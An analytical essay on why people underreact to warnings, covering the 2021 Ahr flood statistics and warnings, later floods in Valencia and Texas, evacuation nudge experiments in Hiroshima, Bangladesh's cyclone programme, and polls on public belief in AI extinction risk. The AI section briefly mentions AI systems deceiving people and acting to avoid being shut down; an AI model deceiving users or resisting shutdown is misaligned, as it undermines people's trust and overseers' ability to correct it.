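A "100-year flood" is one with a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. Before July 2021, the official figure for a 100-year flood at Altenahr was 241 cubic metres of water a second (m³/s), according to *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021* (2023), an article in the district yearbook, Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler. The flood of June 2016 had reached 236 m³/s. Residents had therefore recently experienced a flood close to the official 100-year level, but the 2021 flood was far larger.

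The official figure came from gauge readings that began in the 1940s, so it left out two much larger floods, in 1804 and 1910. In 2014, Thomas Roggenkamp and Jürgen Herget used old flood marks and river cross-sections to estimate that the 1910 flood peaked at about 500 m³/s at Altenahr. Their work also implies a peak of about 1,090 m³/s in 1804, with a possible range of 850 to 1,440 m³/s. A house in Dernau, a few kilometres downstream, also carried marks from both floods, and the Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler traced written records of flooding on the Ahr back to 1348.

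After the disaster, Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022), in *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*, calculated how much the missing floods mattered. They fitted a standard statistical curve to the gauge data alone. Then they added five floods that occurred between 1804 and 1920, and filled the unmeasured years with smaller floods drawn at random from the modern record. They repeated this 10,000 times to allow for uncertainty.

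| | Gauge data only, 1946–2019 | With the historical floods |
|---|---|---|
| 100-year flood | 227 m³/s | 315 m³/s |
| 1,000-year flood | 322 m³/s | 609 m³/s |
| Return period of the 2021 flood | over 100 million years | about 8,700 years |

The return period is the average time between floods of at least that size. For a rare flood of size x, the curve gives approximately:

T ≈ [1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(1/ξ)

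Here μ and σ describe the typical size and spread of each year's largest flood, and ξ controls how quickly the chance falls as floods get bigger. The published flood sizes imply that μ is about 73 m³/s and σ about 29 m³/s for the gauge data, and about 65 and 28 with the historical floods. These hardly differ. But ξ rises from 0.06 to 0.26, which changes the answer for a flood of 1,090 m³/s enormously:

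Gauge data only: 3.1^16.7 ≈ 160 million years

With historical floods: 10.5^3.8 ≈ 8,000 years

The curve based on gauge data, which covered only years without extreme floods, described ordinary floods well but made extreme ones look practically impossible.

Even a return period of 8,700 years is hard to believe. Vorogushyn and colleagues had no reliable peak for 2021, so they assumed it equalled the 1804 peak, which makes two such floods in 218 years. If the true return period were 8,700 years, the chance of two or more such floods in 218 years would be only about 1 in 3,000. That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the period starts and ends with one of the floods. Still, the researchers suspect that the largest floods have different causes from the rest. The Ahr's highest flow of the year usually comes in winter, but the floods of 1804, 1910, 2016 and 2021 all came in summer.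 When the environment office fitted separate curves to summer and winter floods, it got a provisional return period of 450 to 550 years.

The short record also affected the official flood maps. For its "extreme" scenario on the Ahr, the state multiplied the 100-year flood by 1.26, which gives 286 m³/s when the 100-year flood is estimated from the gauge data. Three floods since 1804 had exceeded that flow. The map showed little danger to built-up areas in the town of Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, where 69 of the 134 dead lived. Vorogushyn and colleagues used the shape of the 2016 flood wave to simulate a flood as large as the one in 1804, and it covered almost the same area as the 2021 flood. The state could have drawn a similar map years earlier, though the researchers call it speculation whether such a map would have changed the outcome.

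Officials had practical reasons for leaving the old floods out of the flood maps. Flood estimates based on marks on walls are uncertain, rivers change course, and national guidance did not explicitly require historical data. So an official without normalcy bias could have read the map correctly and concluded that most of the town was safe.

### What residents knew

Thieken and colleagues ran an online survey in the two worst-hit states between late August and mid-October 2021. They analysed 1,315 responses, 892 from North Rhine-Westphalia and 423 from Rhineland-Palatinate. They recruited people mainly through Facebook, local newspapers and mayors, so the sample was not random. People over 80 made up about 0.5% of the sample but 7% of the population, and elderly people were heavily overrepresented among the dead.

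In North Rhine-Westphalia, 35% of respondents had received no warning, compared with 29% in Rhineland-Palatinate. Of those warned, 85% did not expect very severe flooding and 46% did not know how to protect themselves. If those who skipped a question resembled those who answered it, only about one in ten respondents had both received a warning and expected very severe flooding.

On a six-point scale, only 9% of those warned gave the warning's credibility one of the two lowest ratings, while 48% gave it one of the two highest. In PADM terms, most had some threat belief, but they expected a much smaller flood. Normalcy bias could have contributed, since people may have heard "heavy rain" and pictured the usual kind. But the survey cannot separate its effect from that of poor warnings, and many of the warnings were poor. For example, when KATWARN warned of a water level above 5 m at 19:35, it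 advised people to avoid cellars and underground car parks, keep off flooded roads and clear their drains.

The share of people who went without a warning in 2021 was similar to that in the fast floods of 2002, 2010 and 2016, although the researchers had expected the warning system to have performed worse. In slow river floods, such as those of 2011 and 2013, the share was about 5 to 10% in most places. The floods of 2002 and 2016 killed 21 and 11 people in Germany, while the 2021 flood killed 189. The same weaknesses did far more harm in 2021, when the flood was larger, but the share of people without a warning cannot explain why so many more died.

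People who had been through three floods rated their knowledge of what to do about 1.5 points higher on the six-point scale than people who had never been flooded, after allowing for other factors. Earlier floods seem to have taught people something useful, although the survey measured only how much they thought they knew.

### Failing to warn and failing to imagine

Better alarms alone would not have solved the problem at Altenahr. The app's message at 19:35 advised residents to stay out of the cellar. Even if everyone had received it, that advice would not have been enough, because about an hour later the water was halfway up some houses. To give better advice, someone in charge had to recognise what 5 m of water would do to the village, but the official maps did not cover a flood that high.

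By late evening, the damage upstream already showed how severe the flood could be further downstream. Houses were floating away in Altenahr at 22:40, while the gauge at Bad Bodendorf, near the Rhine, did not peak until 04:30. In Sinzig, close to the mouth of the river, 12 residents of a home for people with disabilities drowned in the early hours of 15 July. News of the flooding upstream would have been enough warning if it had reached them along with help to get upstairs or out.

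Officials had reason to act earlier even without knowing that the river would reach 10 m. Suppose an order that afternoon had moved 10,000 people for one night at €200 each, or €2 million in total, and would have saved 50 lives in a severe flood. At the €800,000 per life that Marzocchi and Woo used for Vesuvius, the avoidable loss was €40 million, so evacuation was worth its cost if the chance of such a flood was above 5%. With a forecast 1.5 m above the record, officials could hardly have put the chance lower than that. The lower forecast at 18:25 was a poor reason to relax, because the afternoon's forecasts had varied so widely.

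The rules gave officials some reason to hesitate. In most German states, the head of the district declares an emergency, and the district usually has to pay the costs. District heads are elected politicians who are not required to have training in disaster management. Saxony has reduced the role of judgement by making the declaration automatic when a forecast exceeds the highest warning level.

### The inquiry and the prosecutors

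In September 2021 the conservative opposition in the state parliament filed a motion for a committee of inquiry into what information officials had before the flood and who bore legal and political responsibility (Baldauf, 2021, *Einsetzung eines Untersuchungsausschusses zur Flutkatastrophe in Rheinland-Pfalz*).

Late in the afternoon of 14 July, the state environment ministry said in a press release that no extreme flood was threatening, although its own forecasters had already predicted a water level of 5.19 m at Altenahr. The environment minister at the time later joined the federal government, but resigned from it in April 2022 after criticism of a long holiday she had taken soon after the flood. The state interior minister resigned that October, after police helicopter videos from the night of the flood came to light.

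The committee finished its work in the summer of 2024 with a report of about 2,100 pages. Aussiedlerbote's *Investigation Committee Ahr Flood* reports that the governing parties and the three opposition parties each added statements, and that the opposition again demanded the resignation of two senior state officials. The governing parties mainly blamed the district, whose head had been a conservative, while the conservatives placed more of the blame on the state. Because each side had an interest in defending its own account, the hour-by-hour evidence is more useful than the parties' conclusions.

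In April 2024 the Koblenz public prosecutors closed their investigation of the former head of the district and the leader of his emergency command without bringing charges. They criticised the district's preparations, but considered the flood extraordinary and could not prove that earlier action would have saved particular people. An expert had assessed the emergency command for the prosecutors, and the state's justice minister later asked whether they could publish the final report and the expert's instructions, according to a letter from the Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz (2024). Relatives of some of the dead challenged the decision to close the investigation.

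The prosecutors applied a much stricter test than the one for underreaction. To convict someone of causing a death by failing to act, a court must be almost certain that acting would have prevented that death. If an earlier evacuation had given each of 134 people a 50% chance of surviving, it would have saved 67 of them on average, but a prosecutor could not have proved that it would have saved any particular person.

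### Valencia and the Texas Hill Country

Warnings also came late in two later floods, although officials and residents had more reason to expect flooding. On 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency issued its highest warning for parts of Valencia province at about 7:30 a.m. The University of Valencia had already cancelled classes because of the forecast. The regional government did not send an alert to mobile phones until 20:11, when several towns had been flooding for at least an hour. The alert told people to avoid travelling, which did little to help those in basement garages or ground-floor flats. About 230 people died in the province.

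Regional leaders blamed the river authority, which had sent no e-mail about the flow in the Poyo, a normally dry channel, for about two and a half hours that afternoon. The judge investigating the deaths disagreed. In rulings in 2025, she described the alert as late and wrong in its content, and thought that many of the deaths had been avoidable. She treated two former regional emergency officials as suspects, though these were preliminary findings, not convictions. The president of the region, who had spent much of the afternoon at a restaurant, announced his resignation in November 2025.

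In Texas, the National Weather Service issued a flood watch on the afternoon of 3 July 2025 and a flash flood warning for Kerr County at 1:14 a.m. on 4 July. It issued a more urgent "flash flood emergency" at about 4 a.m. Most people were asleep, and mobile coverage along the Guadalupe River was patchy. The floods killed more than 130 people across the state, including 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp.

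The danger on the Guadalupe was within living memory. A flood in 1987 had killed ten teenagers who were leaving another camp. Kerr County had considered installing flood sirens years before 2025 but had not found the money. After appeals, FEMA had removed dozens of Camp Mystic's buildings from its map of the 100-year floodplain. At a legislative hearing on 31 July 2025, the county's emergency coordinator said he had been ill and asleep when the warnings came. That September, Texas passed laws requiring sirens in flood-prone areas and barring camps from housing children in cabins on floodplains.

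## From believing a warning to acting on it

After landslides killed 75 people in Japan's Hiroshima Prefecture in 2014, officials there began a campaign to teach residents how to protect themselves. Ohtake (2021), in *Can nudges save lives?*, reports that the share of residents who had checked their shelter and the route to it rose from 13.2% in 2015 to 57.2% in 2018. But during the heavy rains of 2018, only 0.74% of people evacuated.

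Ohtake accepts that some of those who stayed may have judged correctly that no landslide would reach them. Even so, hardly anyone went, although four times as many people knew where to go as three years earlier.

### Six messages in Hiroshima

Ohtake and his colleagues tested whether better wording could get more people to leave. In March 2019 they surveyed 5,598 residents of the prefecture, showed each person one of six messages at random, and asked what they would do if officials advised evacuation. The messages were "nudges", which change how options are presented without removing any of them or changing their cost.

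| Message, in short | Would go to a shelter |
|---|---|
| People leave when others do, so by leaving you can save those close to you | 35.7% |
| People leave when others do, so by staying you put lives at risk | 39.5% |
| If you must stay, wear something that can identify you | 31.3% |
| At a shelter you can get food and blankets | 32.6% |
| If you do not go to a shelter, you may not get food or blankets | 33.6% |
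| The prefecture's usual advice about heavy rain | 23.2% |

Two of the pairs differ only in whether they describe a gain or a loss. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, so the researchers expected the loss versions to work better, and they did, slightly. The message about identification uses a similar idea. Someone who feels safe at home sees leaving as a definite inconvenience and may prefer to take the chance that the landslide will miss them, but after picturing rescuers identifying their body, they may see leaving as a gain.

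All five messages did better than the usual advice, but some of the improvement could have come simply from bringing up evacuation. The usual advice was about learning about past damage and making good decisions, and it never mentioned evacuating.

In a follow-up survey that November, 17% of respondents said the most effective message, which was about putting lives at risk, made them feel pressured, and 11% found it repellent, compared with 8% and 3% for the version about saving lives. The prefecture used the gentler version in its own publicity.

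Eight months after the first survey, people who had read the gentler message were still somewhat better prepared. About 70% of them had three days' food and water, compared with 65% of those who had read the usual advice, and 76% said they would probably evacuate if told to, compared with 71%. The differences were small, and several were only weakly significant. The researchers also compared five messages on several outcomes, so a few differences would probably have appeared by chance.

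Between June and November, 1,882 of the respondents received an alert at level 3 or above, but only 101 people left home in advance. Some of the alerts were probably level 3, which asks mainly older people to leave, so those who stayed had not necessarily ignored an instruction. Even so, roughly 5% evacuated, far below the 70% or more who expected to.

The researchers found no difference in evacuation between the six groups, but they could have missed a real effect because only 101 people evacuated, about 17 per group. If one message had raised evacuation by half, about eight more people in its group would have left, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

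Research on COVID-19 found a similar gap. Ohtake and his colleagues showed messages to 4,241 people in four surveys between April and August 2020. A message about protecting people close to you reduced reported contact in the second survey, a week after the first, but not in the later ones, which came a month or more apart. Ohtake also cites a study by Falco and Zaccagni in which messages made people more willing to take precautions but didn't change what they did.

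### What a warning should contain

Mileti and Sorensen's review for FEMA identified five things that a warning should include: who is sending it, what the danger is, where it will strike, when to act, and what to do. The district could have sent a message like this one on the afternoon of the Ahr flood:

> Ahrweiler district, 4 p.m. The Ahr may rise above its record tonight and flood houses in Altenahr up to the windows. If you live near the river, leave by 6 p.m. and walk to the hall on the hill. Take anyone who needs help with you.

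This message is invented, including the hall.

Warnings often omit advice about what to do. The US National Weather Service posts automatic tornado warnings on Twitter (now X), with a map and the number of people, schools and hospitals at risk. In *Tornado Warning Guidance and Graphics*, Sutton, Fischer and Wood tested the effect of adding instructions by showing 273 students either a real warning or one of three altered versions. One added "TAKE COVER NOW" to the text. Another replaced the numbers at risk in the picture with advice to move to an inside room on the lowest floor, away from windows. The third made both changes.

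On a scale from 1 to 5, students who saw the real warning rated their self-efficacy (confidence that they could take the recommended action) at 3.10, while those who saw the altered versions rated it between 4.05 and 4.28. Response efficacy (belief that the action would work) rose from 3.09 to about 4. Understanding improved less, from 3.84 to 4.19. Belief in the warning hardly changed because it was already high, and the students were just as likely to say they would look for more information before acting.

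The large gains in efficacy are less impressive than they look. The survey asked students whether they could "do the actions described in the warning" and whether those actions would keep them safe, but the real warning described no actions, so it was likely to score low. Students who received instructions also found it easier to decide what to do (about 4.1, compared with 3.6). This result is more convincing because the questions about decisions made sense for every version of the warning.

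Most of these students had been under a tornado warning before and probably knew roughly what to do. Instructions could help more when a hazard is unfamiliar, but the experiment did not test this. It also did not measure what anyone did, and the students answered from a safe distance after watching a short video about cats.

### Describing impacts

Impact-based warnings describe the expected damage ("water will reach the upper floors") alongside or instead of the size of the hazard (a river level of 5 m). Sutton and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that these descriptions may matter most in rare events and for visitors, who cannot work out the consequences from experience.

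Warnings that describe the likely impact of a hazard are a sensible idea, but there is little evidence that they change behaviour. In an experiment in New Zealand, Sally Potter and colleagues (2018) compared an impact-based warning of severe wind with an ordinary one. The impact-based warning made people more concerned and helped them understand the likely damage, but it did not make them more likely to say they would act. If the Ahr warnings had described flooded houses, more residents might have realised that the danger was severe, but they would still have needed to know where to go.

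### Telling people about actions or about risk

Messages urging people to prepare before any warning comes can stress the danger or the remedy. Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2012) argue for stressing the remedy in *Communicating Actionable Risk for Terrorism and Other Hazards*. They used telephone interviews from 2007 and 2008 that asked 3,300 US households about four precautions: making an emergency plan, storing supplies, buying protective items, and copying important documents. On average, households had taken 1.2 of the four.

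The best predictor of how many of these precautions people took at home was how many they had seen others take. After controlling for the other factors, people took about one more precaution for every three more they knew acquaintances had taken. Receiving advice about specific precautions also predicted taking them, but less strongly.

The study supports giving people specific advice. People often cite it as showing that information about actions works better than information about risk, but the analysis included no measure of information about risk, so a frightening description of the danger might have worked as well. Even the finding about other people could partly reflect something other than their influence, since someone who has just stored water may start to notice who else has done so, and cautious people tend to have cautious friends.

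Evidence from real evacuations supports the idea that other people influence the decision to leave. In Huang's review of hurricane studies, seeing friends or neighbours leave was one of the better predictors of leaving. But the same influence can keep everyone at home. Hiroshima's officials could not truthfully tell residents that most of their neighbours had left, so the researchers wrote about how one person's departure could affect others. Before an unprecedented event, hardly anyone will have a neighbour who has prepared for it.

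### Plans that depend less on persuasion

Officials can also make decisions in advance, so that fewer people have to be convinced on the day. They can set triggers, which are rules that tie a measurement or forecast to an automatic action. Bangladesh ranks its cyclone warnings from 1 to 11, and each level sets off its own measures, from getting torches and radios ready to moving people into shelters, according to The New Humanitarian's *How Bangladesh is beating the odds on climate disaster deaths*.

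A trigger could have helped in the Ahr valley. If the district had decided years earlier to evacuate the riverside whenever forecasters predicted a record flood, the mid-afternoon forecast would have started the evacuation about five hours before houses in Altenahr were half under water. The evening forecast was lower but still above the record, so it would not have stopped the evacuation. Nobody would have had to imagine a 10 m flood or decide whether declaring an emergency was worth the risk to their career.

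A good trigger is easier to choose in hindsight than in advance. If the threshold is too low, people evacuate repeatedly for nothing, and if it is too high, it may not be reached until the roads are already flooded. Triggers also don't help with dangers that nobody measures.

Drills make a response familiar before people need it, but people can learn the wrong response from them, as they did from the drill at Unosumai's disaster prevention centre. The Kamaishi pupils had practised too, but they had also learned in lessons to keep going if the first refuge looked unsafe.

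Unlike a general broadcast, someone persuading residents at the door can answer their questions, confirm that the warning covers their house, and find out who cannot walk. Ohtake cites a Japanese study in which appeals from police, firefighters and local officers helped people recognise the danger and act on it. Visits take time and staff, so they suit a cyclone with two days' notice better than a tornado.

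Aid agencies have also used triggers to release money. In July 2020 the World Food Programme used a flood forecast to send about $53 each to some 23,000 households in Bangladesh before the water peaked, without waiting for proof of losses. Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021) compared these households with similar ones that received no money, and found that recipients were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. The study is good evidence that early cash reduces hardship, but it did not test whether cash gets people out of danger.

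### Bangladesh's cyclone programme

Bangladesh has combined most of these measures for fifty years. After the Bhola cyclone of 1970, the government and the Red Crescent set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, which now has 76,000 volunteers. *Building Resilience from the Grassroots* describes their village units of ten women and ten men. The volunteers go through their own communities with megaphones and hand-held sirens, then help disabled people, pregnant women, children and frail elderly people reach shelters.

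Deaths have fallen greatly. The table lists them alongside evacuation rates from separate surveys, which Alam (2026) compiled in *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing*.

| Cyclone | Deaths in Bangladesh | Evacuated |
|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | 300,000–500,000 | under 1% |
| Gorky, 1991 | about 140,000 | 30.5% |
| Sidr, 2007 | 3,406 | 41.4% |

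The figures are uncertain. *The Bangladesh Cyclone of 1991* (Chowdhury et al., 1993) reports an estimate of just over 67,000 deaths for that storm, and *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh* (Haque, Hashizume and colleagues) gives 4,234 for Sidr.

Evacuation alone cannot explain the fall in deaths from 1991 to 2007. The share of people who evacuated rose from 30.5% to 41.4%. If everyone who evacuated survived, and staying was equally dangerous in both storms, that rise would have cut deaths by only about 16%. Deaths actually fell by about 98%, or 95% using the lower estimate for 1991. The people who left in 2007 may have been those in the most danger, in which case evacuation mattered more than this calculation suggests. Even so, either staying must have been much less deadly in 2007, or far fewer people must have been in the path of the surge.

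Both are likely. Gorky and Sidr had similar winds, but Paul (2009), in *Why relatively fewer people died?*, points to differences in the duration of the storm and its surge, the time and place of landfall, the coastal vegetation and the embankments. Gorky's surge reached up to 30 feet in 1991, and Sidr's reached up to 20 feet in 2007. Sidr also arrived at low tide, on the least populated stretch of the country's coast, where mangrove forest absorbed some of its force. Later storms are even harder to compare. Cyclone Amphan killed only about 20 people in Bangladesh in 2020, after some 2.4 million had moved to shelters, but it came ashore in India.

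There is more direct evidence for shelters. In May 1985 a cyclone struck two neighbouring islands. *Cyclone Deaths in Bangladesh, May 1985* (2012) reports that the families studied on Urir Char, which had no shelters, lost 40% of their members, compared with 3.4% on Sandwip, which had at least eight shelters. The islands may have differed in other ways, such as elevation. However, a survey of 1,123 people after the 1991 cyclone found a similar contrast between individuals. Nearly 22% of those who did not reach a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who reached one survived. People who were already close to such a building, or strong enough to get there, may have had better chances anyway, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

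According to a comparison of storms in the region cited by The New Humanitarian, the shelter programme cut deaths by 75% between 1990 and 2015. Even if that is right, a 75% cut from 140,000 would have left 35,000 deaths, ten times as many as Sidr caused. Haque and colleagues believed that shelters, embankments and awareness campaigns had saved many lives, but acknowledged having no scientific evidence of the precise effect of each.

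Myanmar had no such system when Cyclone Nargis struck in May 2008 and left more than 140,000 people dead or missing, although international forecasters had warned of the storm several days ahead. Haque and colleagues blame poor communication and a lack of government responsibility, and they found no published information on shelters in the country before the storm. Nargis also hit a low, crowded delta, so a good warning system might not have reduced deaths to the level of Sidr.

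In Bangladesh, too, people who trust cyclone warnings don't always evacuate. Alam interviewed 362 heads of household aged 59 or over who lived near the coast. Of these, 94% said they trusted the warnings, compared with 54% who recalled trusting them in 1991. Yet 37% had not evacuated in the most recent severe cyclone, so at least 31% of those interviewed trusted the warnings and stayed.

About half of those who stayed had sturdy homes, which can be a good reason to stay. Others worried about theft or would not leave their animals. Families sometimes waited for a higher warning level, and by then fallen trees or flooded tracks had blocked the road. On Maheskhali island, 10 of 33 respondents said they had gone home because the shelter had no room for them. They had believed the warning and acted on it, so a stronger message would not have helped them.

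### Which measures have the best evidence

The best-designed studies, randomised trials of messages, can show that wording changed what people believed or intended, but they did not measure what people did. Studies of shelters and official orders looked at deaths and departures, but without random assignment. The table lists first the measures with the strongest evidence of an effect on what people did or what happened to them.

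| Measure | Best evidence | Effect found |
|---|---|---|
| Solid shelter within reach | Bangladesh, 1985 and 1991 | Far fewer deaths |
| Clear official orders | Huang's review of real hurricanes | More evacuation |
| Money released on a forecast | Bangladesh, 2020 | Less hunger |
| Drills and lessons | Kamaishi, 2011 | High survival, but no untaught group |
| Instructions in a warning | Sutton and colleagues | Easier decisions |
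| Nudges | Ohtake | Stronger intentions, no clear change in evacuation |
| Descriptions of impacts | Potter and colleagues | More concern, no change in intentions |
| Automatic triggers | Reconstructions of past disasters | Untested |

Door-to-door visits are hard to rank because in Bangladesh they came with shelters and better forecasts, and no study has separated their effect from the effects of those other measures. A measure that ranks low may still work. Adding a line of instructions to a warning costs almost nothing, so it is worth doing on weaker evidence than a new shelter would need.

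Almost all of this evidence comes from familiar hazards. Bangladesh's coast has a long history of cyclones, and the students in the tornado experiment had grown up with tornado warnings. Only the Kamaishi lessons were tested by an event far larger than the official forecasts. A shelter should be the easiest measure to apply to an unfamiliar storm, because it protects people whatever they think of the warning, provided it stands above the water. Officials could test a trigger on old forecasts by counting how often it would have led to needless evacuations.

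## Warnings of AI catastrophe, 2023 to 2026

Cyclones, tsunamis and banking crises surprised people in the earlier cases, but all had happened somewhere before. No AI system has caused a disaster with mass casualties, yet since 2023 many of the people who build the most capable systems have warned that a future system might kill everyone. Many Americans tell pollsters this could happen, but few have changed their behavior. Whether they are underreacting depends on how large the danger is, and published estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

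### Yudkowsky's use of flood research

In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on Burton, Kates and White's account of how people come to expect only floods of a familiar size. By the same reasoning, a society that has coped with many minor technological accidents may assume it could cope with any accident.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on separate evidence that the large danger exists, because people would feel just as calm if no catastrophe were coming. Old flood marks can show how high a river might rise, but nothing comparable exists for AI.

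In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room experiment. He argued that a fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that the others have heard it too, and he expected no such signal for AI.

### The warnings in order

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did so. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement did not call for any specific action. Its signatories included the computer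 scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

A third statement, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developing superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported doing so.

Employees of AI companies issued an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, but a resignation in September drew far more attention. According to SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at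 more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI firms to slow down, as Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) reported. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay.

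On 28 September, Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to act before AI systems could automate AI research and rapidly improve themselves, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, much higher than Hubinger's estimate.

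The predicted dates also moved closer. In November Hinton prepared to address European leaders in Dublin. Antena 3's *„Nașul AI” îi avertizează pe liderii UE* reports that he had been telling people a catastrophe might come within ten years, until he heard another researcher, Paul Christiano, say it could happen within 18 months. Christiano saw a high risk of AI taking control within three years. Later, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced that "Superintelligence is arriving" and asked the industry to change course. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that members of Congress responded with renewed calls for a pause or a ban.

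### What the polls measure

In the best-known poll, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults in late October 2025 how likely several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% chose "very likely" and 34% "somewhat likely", or 53% together after rounding.

Other answers in the same poll suggest that many of these beliefs were loosely held. While 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intelligent for humans to control. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents called both likely. The published results for these predictions include no "not sure" answers, although 13% gave that answer when asked whether AI would be good or bad for humanity. Some undecided respondents probably chose "somewhat likely" instead.

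Later polls produced very different figures. In early summer 2026, Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. After Coxon's resignation, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about human survival. An October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that 33% saw a high risk of extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

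| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| POLITICO, 13–15 September 2026 | Advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
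| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

Differences in the polls' wording can explain much of this spread. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably be "very concerned" and still not call it "likely". None of them asked for a probability, which a researcher would need to compare people's beliefs with the evidence.

It also means that the POLITICO figure is weak evidence that the September warnings changed people's minds. SmarterArticles says that belief "rose on cue", but the 53% and 63% figures come from two different questions. Quinnipiac University asked the same question in March and September, and found that the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was little changed, at 53% in September.

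YouGov has polled people over a longer period about their concern that AI will end the human race. In spring 2023, soon after the first open letter, it found that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. By late 2024, the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) found that concern rose again during 2025. AI systems improved throughout this period, even while concern was falling.

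### The public and the stages of the PADM

No survey has followed the same people from hearing about AI risk to acting on it, but separate polls give a rough picture of each stage in the Protective Action Decision Model (PADM).

| Stage | Evidence from US polls |
|---|---|
| Awareness | 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI |
| Threat belief | 27% to 73%, depending on the question |
| Personal relevance | 47% expected a mostly negative effect on humanity, 32% on their own lives |
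| Known actions | 8 in 10 voters wanted a careful approach, but few agreed on who should regulate |
| Efficacy | 67% doubted that the federal government would ensure appropriate use |
| Behaviour | 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues |

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's awareness figure covers AI in general, not the warnings. People can also know less than they think. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), just under half of adults correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer knew what it could do to avoid being shut down. The institute campaigns on this subject, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. But Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) also reports a gap between what people know about AI and what they think they know.

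People consistently see AI as a greater danger to others than to themselves. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 48.6% considered it very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7% considered it that risky for the average American. This gap makes sense for job losses but is odd for extinction, which would kill the respondent too. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, at least 21% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but did not expect it to have a mostly negative effect on their own lives. The question set no date, so some may have expected extinction to happen after their own deaths. Others may have been thinking of everyday uses when they answered about their own lives.

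Most people seem to get stuck at the next two stages. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported broad support for caution but little agreement on who should be in charge. Quinnipiac University found that 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Such measures are for somebody else to carry out, and most people doubt that anybody will. In a CBS News poll (2026), 47% said that the federal government probably would not ensure appropriate use of AI, and another 20% were certain it would not. About half of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, according to The Pulse of NH, and Quinnipiac University found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

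Very little visible action has followed. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. Since 27% thought extinction likely, only about 2% of voters both thought so and ranked AI that highly. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London, in what the organisers called the largest protest specifically about AI safety.

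Giving up chatbots would not protect anyone from extinction, so opening one after reading a warning of extinction is poor evidence of complacency, though SmarterArticles finds it strange. Campaigning is a better test, but whether it is worth the effort depends on whose losses are counted.

Suppose a million people each spend a day campaigning, and together they lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each has lowered it by one in 100 million. For someone with forty years to live, that is worth about 13 seconds of expected life, so a purely selfish person would not find it worth a day. But across all 8 billion people, each day of campaigning would save 80 lives on average. Nobody knows whether campaigning has that much effect, but if it does, even a modest concern for strangers would justify the effort.

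### Experiments with AI-risk messages

Critics have argued that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits.

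The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them much more. This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument. It does not rule out that the warnings take up the time of journalists and legislators, who have to choose which subjects to work on.

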